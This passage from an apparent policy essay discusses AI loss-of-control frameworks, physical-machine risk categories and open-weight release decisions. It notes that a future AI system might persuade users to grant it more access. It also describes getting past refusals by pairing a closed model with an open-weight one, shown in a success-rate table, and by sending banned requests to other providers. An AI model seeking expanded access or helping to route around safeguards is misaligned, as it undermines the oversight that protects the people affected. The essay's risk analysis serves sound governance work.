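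OpenAI decided that the remaining risk was low enough to begin releasing Astra on 3 September. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards may flag legitimate work as misuse and slow or stop it, including long tasks unrelated to security. A stopped task on a computer is usually just a nuisance, but if the agent were controlling a crane or a chemical process, the equipment would need its own way of reaching a safe state when the commands stopped.

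### What a system may touch

The *Loss of Control Playbook*, by Stix and colleagues at the research organisation Apollo Research, puts more weight on where people use an AI system. Researchers don't yet understand well which abilities and tendencies in a model lead to loss of control. Its surroundings are easier to inspect and change, so the playbook concentrates on three things:

- The *deployment context* is the system's job and the place where it does it.
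- Its *affordances* are the resources and connections through which it could affect the world.
- Its *permissions* are what people authorise it to do with them.

An AI system at a waterworks might summarise maintenance records or adjust the pumps. Both jobs are in a high-stakes setting, but the first needs no connection to the pump controls. Under the playbook, the owner would ask whether the second needs one, consider everything the system could do through it, and give the system as few permissions as possible. For example, it might be allowed to change pump speeds within a narrow range but not to switch off alarms. The owner would also check whether a pump failure could spread to a hospital or power station. This assessment deals with machines more directly than a test of the model alone.

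It also has limits. A developer can't inspect every customer's site, so much of the work would fall to the plant's owner, who may know little about AI. Owners also save money by giving AI systems more to do, which pushes them to widen the permissions. Stix and colleagues warn that a future system might persuade users to give it more access. A capable hacker could also take access that nobody granted, so software permissions protect less well than leaving equipment physically disconnected.

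The playbook sorts incidents by severity and by how hard they are to stop. A "deviation" causes limited harm, "bounded" loss of control causes great harm that people can still contain, perhaps at great cost, and "strict" loss of control ends in human extinction. Stix and colleagues placed 12 scenarios from earlier research on this scale, using economic damage as a stand-in for both severity and persistence. A common measure makes different incidents comparable, but economic damage is an awkward measure for an accident that kills many people and damages little property.

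Stix and colleagues argue that society will probably reach a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have, or could obtain, enough ability and access to cause loss of control. A misaligned system or an ordinary malfunction could then trigger that loss. They think it highly likely that society will eventually face such a threat, but give no probability or date. Their argument supports keeping emergency plans ready and limiting AI systems' access now, but is much less useful for deciding how much to spend on either.

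### Whether machines need a category of their own

OpenAI tracks a danger closely only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, largely new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. These five criteria are a useful test of whether control of machines deserves a separate category. It meets some of them more easily than others. The path to harm is plausible, and an injury from a moving machine is immediate and often permanent.

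It is less clear whether these harms are new, because Stuxnet damaged industrial equipment long before modern AI. But OpenAI also counts a harm as new if AI puts it within reach of a different attacker or makes it much cheaper. An attack that previously took a state's intelligence service would count if AI let one person carry it out. Severity is harder to establish under the older framework. An attack on a port or a water supply could be terrible without killing thousands, and RAND's extinction scenarios require far more control than any present AI has.

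The best reason for a separate category is that some dangerous abilities don't fit the existing ones. The freelancers who used Claude on software for a drone swarm, for example, weren't making a pathogen or breaking into a network. Sun and colleagues also found that models refused far fewer harmful requests when controlling a robot, so text-only tests may miss some of the danger. A separate category would give developers a reason to test both how well a model controls machines and whether it recognises a dangerous physical action.

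However, a new category could duplicate existing tests. To seize a power station, an AI mainly needs to be good at hacking, and the earlier Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary computing sections of UK AISI's industrial range. The danger also depends heavily on the machine it controls. The same model could be harmless with a toy arm and deadly with an armed drone, which suggests regulating machines and permissions rather than setting one threshold for the model. A company can also prohibit a use without tracking it as a catastrophic risk, as OpenAI did when it moved political persuasion out of its framework and left it to its other policies.

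OpenAI has "research categories" for dangers that don't yet meet all five criteria, including nuclear weapons and long sequences of independent action. Control of machines seems to belong there for now. Developers could build tests involving realistic industrial equipment, robot fleets and weapons guidance before deciding where a threshold should go, which would be better than waiting for a mass-casualty incident to settle the question.

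OpenAI's 2025 framework also has a weakness in how it handles misaligned AI that can control machines. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* notes that only the cyber category triggers safeguards against misalignment. A model that was skilled with robots but poor at hacking might not trigger them, even if its owner gave it a warehouse full of robots that it could control without hacking.

### Open weights and combinations of models

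Assessments of a single model work best when its developer keeps control of it. OpenAI protects against malicious users mainly through refusals, monitoring and access limits, none of which it could rely on after an open-weight release. It therefore treats releasing the weights as a change that can require a new assessment, and says its tests should account for users who train the model further. Google DeepMind would accept an open release of a model that had reached a threshold if it judged that the benefits outweighed the risks.

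Other companies' releases complicate the assessment as well. Google DeepMind reasons that if similar models are already public with few safeguards, releasing its own probably adds little risk. But if five companies released similar models in the same month, each could cite the other four to justify its own release. OpenAI also allows itself to relax its safeguards when a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. To do so, it must conclude that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce it, and stay more protective than the competitor. These conditions would slow a race to weaker safeguards but might not stop it.

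People can also combine models. In a hypothetical three-step attack, someone could use a closed model that is very capable but usually refuses the last step, then complete that step with an open-weight model that is weak at the first two but good at the last.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Whole attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Closed model alone** | 90% | 90% | 5% | 4% |
| **Open-weight model alone** | 20% | 20% | 90% | 4% |
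| **Best model for each step** | 90% | 90% | 90% | 73% |

Two separate assessments would each find a success rate of about 4 per cent and miss the danger. Real users already combine models. The thief of the Mexican records used Claude and GPT-4.1 together, and one biology platform sent sensitive requests to other companies' models after Anthropic banned its accounts. *Dimensional Characterization* finds a clearer case for biological risk when someone combines a language model with specialised biological tools than when they use the language model alone. A robot can also use one model to plan a job and another to move its arm, so testing either model alone would understate what the robot can do.

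Developers test some combinations. OpenAI let Astra use up to 64 subordinate agents in its expert-led hacking tests, and Google DeepMind tries to assess the systems that people are likely to build around a model. But no developer can test its model with every competitor's, including those that don't exist yet. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* partly addresses this by committing the company to record foreseeable conditions that might undermine its reasons for accepting a risk. One obvious condition to include would be the release of an open-weight model that can do the steps OpenAI's model refuses.
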